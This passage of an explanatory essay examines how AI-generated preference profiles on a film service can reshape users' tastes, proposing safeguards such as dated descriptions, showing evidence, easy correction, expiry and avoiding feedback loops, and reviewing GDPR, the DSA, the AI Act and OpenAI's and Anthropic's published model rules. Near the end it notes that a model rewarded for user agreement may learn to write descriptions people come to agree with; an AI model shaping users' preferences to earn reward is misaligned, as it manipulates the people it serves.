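Changes can also cancel out in the average when everybody accepts their profile. If Marta reads that she likes quiet films and her neighbour reads that he doesn't, and both move 5 points towards their descriptions, their average liking for quiet films stays the same. The $25 offer in Farronato's study creates a similar problem, because it pushes people who prefer ordinary ads towards personalised ones and everyone else the opposite way. The plan is to analyse the two groups separately. In a study of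 accurate profiles, researchers should likewise record whether each person moved towards or away from their own description. The raised and lowered profiles don't have this problem, because a raised profile is higher than the accurate one for everybody who reads it.

The most useful check is still to predict who will resist, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did. Researchers could ask people beforehand how sure they are of their tastes and how much they dislike being told what to do, then calculate uptake separately for each group. They should choose the groups before looking at the results, because anyone who divides 3,500 people in enough ways will find one group that seems to have moved towards its profile and another that seems to have moved away.

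## How to limit unwanted change

If a film service runs the five-group experiment and finds that its profiles shift people's tastes, it could stop showing the profiles, or it could change what they contain, when people see them and what the system learns afterwards. No study seems to have measured whether any of these safeguards reduces uptake. Researchers have tried a few of them for other purposes, such as privacy. The case for the rest is inferred from experiments on labels, anchors and swapped choices.

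### Asking people first

The service could ask Marta what she has enjoyed lately, save her answer, and only then show its own description next to hers. This should weaken anchoring, because she searches her memory before the profile can influence what she recalls. It may also help her spot mistakes. In the Swedish study of reversed political opinions, people who had just stated their views caught about half of the reversals. But everyone in that study stated their views first, so we can't tell from it how much doing so helped.

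Asking people about their preferences first doesn't prevent them from adopting a description they see afterwards. García-Arch and colleagues' participants rated themselves before they saw anyone else's score, and their ratings still moved towards scores that fitted them. The question can also create an opinion. If Marta has never thought about quiet films, she will form a view on the spot and may then stick to it, as Walther and colleagues' students seemed to do with what they had just written. The service should therefore ask an open question and treat her answer as something she said one evening rather than a settled preference. However, many people find open questions about their tastes hard to answer.

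### Describing behaviour with a date

Readers should be less likely to adopt a description as part of their identity when it covers one month ("You watched six documentaries in May") than when it covers the whole person ("You're a documentary lover"). The dated version should also provoke less reactance because it doesn't tell readers what they are. Sun and colleagues concluded from the MovieLens trial that a flat, declarative summary can feel as if the AI is "bullying" the user with a simplistic label. They recommend inviting people to elaborate instead, but they didn't compare different wordings.

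The dated version could also be more persuasive than the label, because it describes people's past behavior, which Bem thought they use to infer their tastes. The restaurant ad similarly worked better when students thought it was based on their browsing. Six documentaries may be most of what someone watched in May or a small part of it, so the dated version should also say how much they watched in total. A service could compare the two wordings by showing each to a random half of its users and measuring their choices a month later.

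### Showing the evidence and the uncertainty

Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues used the messages behind each inference to tell whether the tool had misunderstood them or made something up, and to decide what to correct. One participant found that the tool had inferred an interest in acting because they had once brainstormed ideas for a business course. Another had pasted in a job description, and the tool had treated a detail in it as a fact about them. Seeing the source messages reminds people of the context the profile left out, which should protect them from adopting a preference they never had.

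Evidence can also mislead, because the system chooses it. Three quiet films that Marta loved will make the description look right if the page leaves out the two quiet films she abandoned. Selective recall drives anchoring in the same way, but here the software does the selecting. The page should show examples that contradict the description as well as examples that support it.

Presenting a description as uncertain might reduce its influence on people's preferences. In the first television experiment, a prediction that the researchers called tentative seemed to influence ratings less, though chance could explain the difference. But vague hedging makes people less likely to resist a description. "You may sometimes enjoy quieter films" will annoy hardly anyone, and it is hard to reject because it is true of nearly everyone, like the sketch that Forer gave his students. It is better to say how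 little evidence there is ("this is based on nine films"), because readers can judge that for themselves.

Confidence scores look more rigorous than they are. In Monteiro and colleagues' sick-leave example, the tool assigns 78% confidence to the claim that the user may feel pressure to work while ill. That percentage is a model's estimate, and Sun, Zhang and Sheng found that some models greatly underestimate how many of their own claims lack support. Readers can also anchor on the percentage.

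### Offering rival descriptions

Showing Marta two descriptions that fit her viewing equally well, such as "You like quiet films" and "You like short films", should weaken anchoring by prompting her to recall evidence for more than one answer. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer gave car experts a high or a low suggested price for a used car, and experts who had to think of reasons against the suggestion followed it less. However, someone who only glances at two descriptions may not think of reasons against either.

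The MovieLens software instead dropped dislikes that seemed to contradict a user's likes. Those contradictions may have been worth showing. If someone gives five stars to some slow films and one star to others, "slow" doesn't describe their taste, and they could probably explain the difference if asked.

Offering Marta a choice of descriptions can also backfire, because the system writes all the options and she may then defend the one she picks. People in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had never made, so people may defend a choice they did make even more strongly. The page should include a "neither" option and an empty box where Marta can write her own description.

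### Correction and deletion

An edit button should make people less likely either to adopt the description as part of their identity or to react against it. The students in Swann and Hill's experiment hardly changed their self-ratings when they could answer back. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study wanted to answer back too, saying, "chat, you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time."

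A button for fixing errors doesn't address complaints about accurate inferences. Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate, but they thought 23 of those were of little use for the system to know, and they were uncomfortable with 15. In such cases, some people wanted to keep the inference but restrict its use. Average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI platform used an inference to improve conversations, compared with 2.58 when advertisers used it. Unlike rewording a sentence, restricting an inference's use limits the exposure route.

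Most MovieLens users never edited anything, so a service that treats unedited lines as approved will record most of its mistakes as correct. Correcting a line may not fully undo its influence, especially if people spend a long time on it, as the Swedish study suggested. Correcting a line should therefore take one click, and the service shouldn't ask for a reason.

Deleting a description has to also delete the system's guess behind it. If Marta deletes "quiet, serious films" and her home page still recommends the same films, the guess continues to affect what she watches, but she can no longer see it.

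### Expiry

Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted inferences drawn from a task to expire when the task ended. One complained that the system treats something mentioned once as "a large core memory". Letting inferences expire should slow any looping effect, because an old description can't keep influencing the behaviour on which the next one is based.

*Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how an outdated rule can go unnoticed. Illingworth had told a research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful writing in the field then began to appear as preprints and white papers, and for months the tool left it out. The only clue was that colleagues kept emailing papers the tool should have found. Illingworth had written the rule and could find it by reading the file, but someone whose assistant guessed a rule for them might never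 think to look for it.

Some information, such as a nut allergy, should not expire. Automatic renewal can also defeat the purpose of expiry. The MovieLens software rewrote a summary once someone had added ten new ratings, or a tenth of their previous total. If a service's old profile influenced the person's new behaviour, a rewritten line may repeat the same mistake. Asking the person "Is this still true?" avoids that problem but makes them read the line again.

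### Showing the profile only on request

Showing the description only on request should reduce every effect of reading it, because people can't adopt, anchor on or rebel against a description they never see. It also spares them unwelcome surprises. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues came across an inference about her perseverance through caregiving and intensive coursework, which brought back memories of those struggles. She said she was uncomfortable partly because she "wasn't expecting to see this".

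But the description could still change people's preferences through what they are exposed to, and people can't object to a line in it that they have never read. Another participant found it "creepy" for a system to change how it talked to them, and minded visible, ad-style recommendations less.

A reasonable compromise is to put the description on a page that is easy to find, and not to show it in pop-ups, feed labels or remarks in the middle of a conversation. Fewer people will see it this way, and those who don't won't correct any errors in it.

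### One profile, rewritten

Suppose Marta's service writes: "You're a serious-film person at heart. You love quiet, slow dramas and have no patience for comedies. Long films aren't for you. A viewer like you won't want to miss tonight's premiere." A safer version might look like this.

| Original | Safer version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| You're a serious-film person at heart. | (Deleted) | The service has a record of films, and this line turns it into an identity that could spread to books and friends. |
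| You love quiet, slow dramas. | You finished nine films here in May. Six were dramas that other viewers tagged "quiet" or "slow". We had put five of those six on your home page. | The date and total show how far the evidence goes, and the last sentence tells her about the service's own influence. |
| You have no patience for comedies. | You started four comedies and stopped three of them. We don't know why. | This keeps the fact and drops the guessed motive. She may have been tired or interrupted. |
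| Long films aren't for you. | Eight of the nine films ran under 100 minutes. You may like quiet films, short films, both or neither. | The rival explanations give her something to compare. |
| A viewer like you won't want to miss tonight's premiere. | (Deleted) | This sets an expectation, which could produce either compliance or reactance. |
| (Nothing) | This summary ends on 31 July. You can see the films, correct a line, or delete it and stop us using it. | She can check the claims, and they won't outlast the summer. |

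Before showing her any of this, the service would ask what she has enjoyed lately.

The new version is more than twice as long and much duller, so many readers will skim it. Some will still conclude from six quiet dramas out of nine that they are serious-film people. The new version also reveals more to a housemate who glances at the screen. And it is less helpful to a newcomer who wanted words for a vague taste, since "quiet, slow dramas" might have been the phrase they needed.

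### What the system should learn from readers

A service shouldn't count what people do after reading a profile as independent confirmation of it. To avoid this, it has to record whether someone read the relevant line of the profile before choosing a film, and whether it used the profile in deciding to show them that film.

Suppose the service begins with even odds that Marta prefers quiet films. From a neutral list, a person who prefers them picks one 70% of the time, and a person who doesn't picks one 40% of the time. Each quiet film she picks multiplies the odds by 70 ÷ 40, or 1.75. After ten such picks, the odds are about 269 to 1 that she prefers quiet films.

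Now suppose she has read her profile and her home page is full of quiet films. Either kind of person would then usually pick a quiet film, say 90% of the time for one kind and 85% for the other. Each pick multiplies the odds by about 1.06, so ten picks raise them to only about 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%. A service that treats these picks as if they came from a neutral list will calculate a probability of more than 99% instead of 64%. The percentages are invented and the calculation assumes the picks are independent, but any profile that steers choices will cause an error in the same direction.

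The service learns more from rejections. If Marta passes over that page of quiet films to find a comedy, the odds shift against the description by a factor of 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5. Discounting the other choices, though, will make the profile slow to register a real change in her tastes. Putting a few randomly chosen films on the home page would let the service observe some behaviour that its recommendations hadn't steered.

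The service should also keep a small, randomly chosen hidden-profile group after the experiment ends, and compare it with readers again whenever the service changes how it writes profiles. To be fair to that group, the service could replace its members every few months and show the profile to any member who asks, while still counting that person in the hidden-profile group.

Finally, the company shouldn't reward a model when users agree with its description of them. A model trained on answers to "Does this sound like you?" may learn to write descriptions that fit almost anyone, like Forer's sketch. It may also learn to write descriptions that people grow to agree with, which is the incentive to change preferences that Carroll and colleagues analysed. A better measure is how well a description predicts a person's choices when that person hasn't read it. Another is whether people can pick out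 their own profile when it is mixed with three strangers' profiles. If the profiles were identical, like Forer's sketches, people would be right only a quarter of the time. The company should still update a user's profile when they correct it, but it shouldn't use the correction to score the model.

### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) counts automatically evaluating someone's preferences and interests as profiling, so it covers preference profiles. Article 15 lets people get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a service's guesses about Marta are data she can ask to see. Article 16 lets her demand that the company correct inaccurate data, and Article 21 lets her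 object to profiling that the company justifies by its legitimate interests.

A company therefore can't simply refuse to show a European user their profile, although it doesn't have to display one unasked. Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions, helps Marta very little because it applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which film recommendations hardly ever have. None of these rights addresses how reading a profile affects people.

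The Digital Services Act deals with the exposure route. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. This explanation can be general and needn't include what a system has concluded about a particular user. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, such as Instagram, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. A service that only streams films it has licensed probably falls outside these rules, because they cover platforms that publish material on their users' behalf.

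Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It almost certainly doesn't cover an honest mistake that puts Daniel off novels, but it might cover a company that deliberately writes false profiles to push vulnerable people into ruinous spending.

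### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rules

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The guidance is now organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

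A new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to several of the safeguards above. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, reports that GPT shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. That would rule out the lentil mistake. GPT must also never let inferred preferences override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, and it should answer completely and accurately when users ask how it used their context. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that GPT must separate what users said from what it inferred, and mustn't make unfounded claims about what it has stored, deleted or forgotten.

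The same report gives the example of a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation if GPT simply places the order or flatly refuses. GPT should instead ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the principle behind this approach in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. GPT can help people reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might conclude as "a decision the user has already made".

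Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. Preference profiles are a difficult case because most of their lines are guesses, whereas the person who wanted the cake had stated a rule. If an assistant asks Marta whether an action film is "a deliberate exception", it tells her its guess about what sort of viewer she is just as she is choosing. It could instead use the guess without mentioning it. According to Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's guidance is that GPT should work context in silently or naturally where possible. That would avoid labelling Marta but leave her less aware of the profile's influence.

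Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, so Claude has to work out how broad principles apply to a profile. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and influence beliefs only through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. For example, Claude could easily tell Marta that it was showing her the films behind a description, but not that it had chosen the wording to keep her watching longest.

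Anthropic also wants people to rely on Claude only in ways they would endorse on reflection. When applied to a profile, this standard has the same weakness as Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges, because people's preferences may already have changed to fit the description by the time they reflect.
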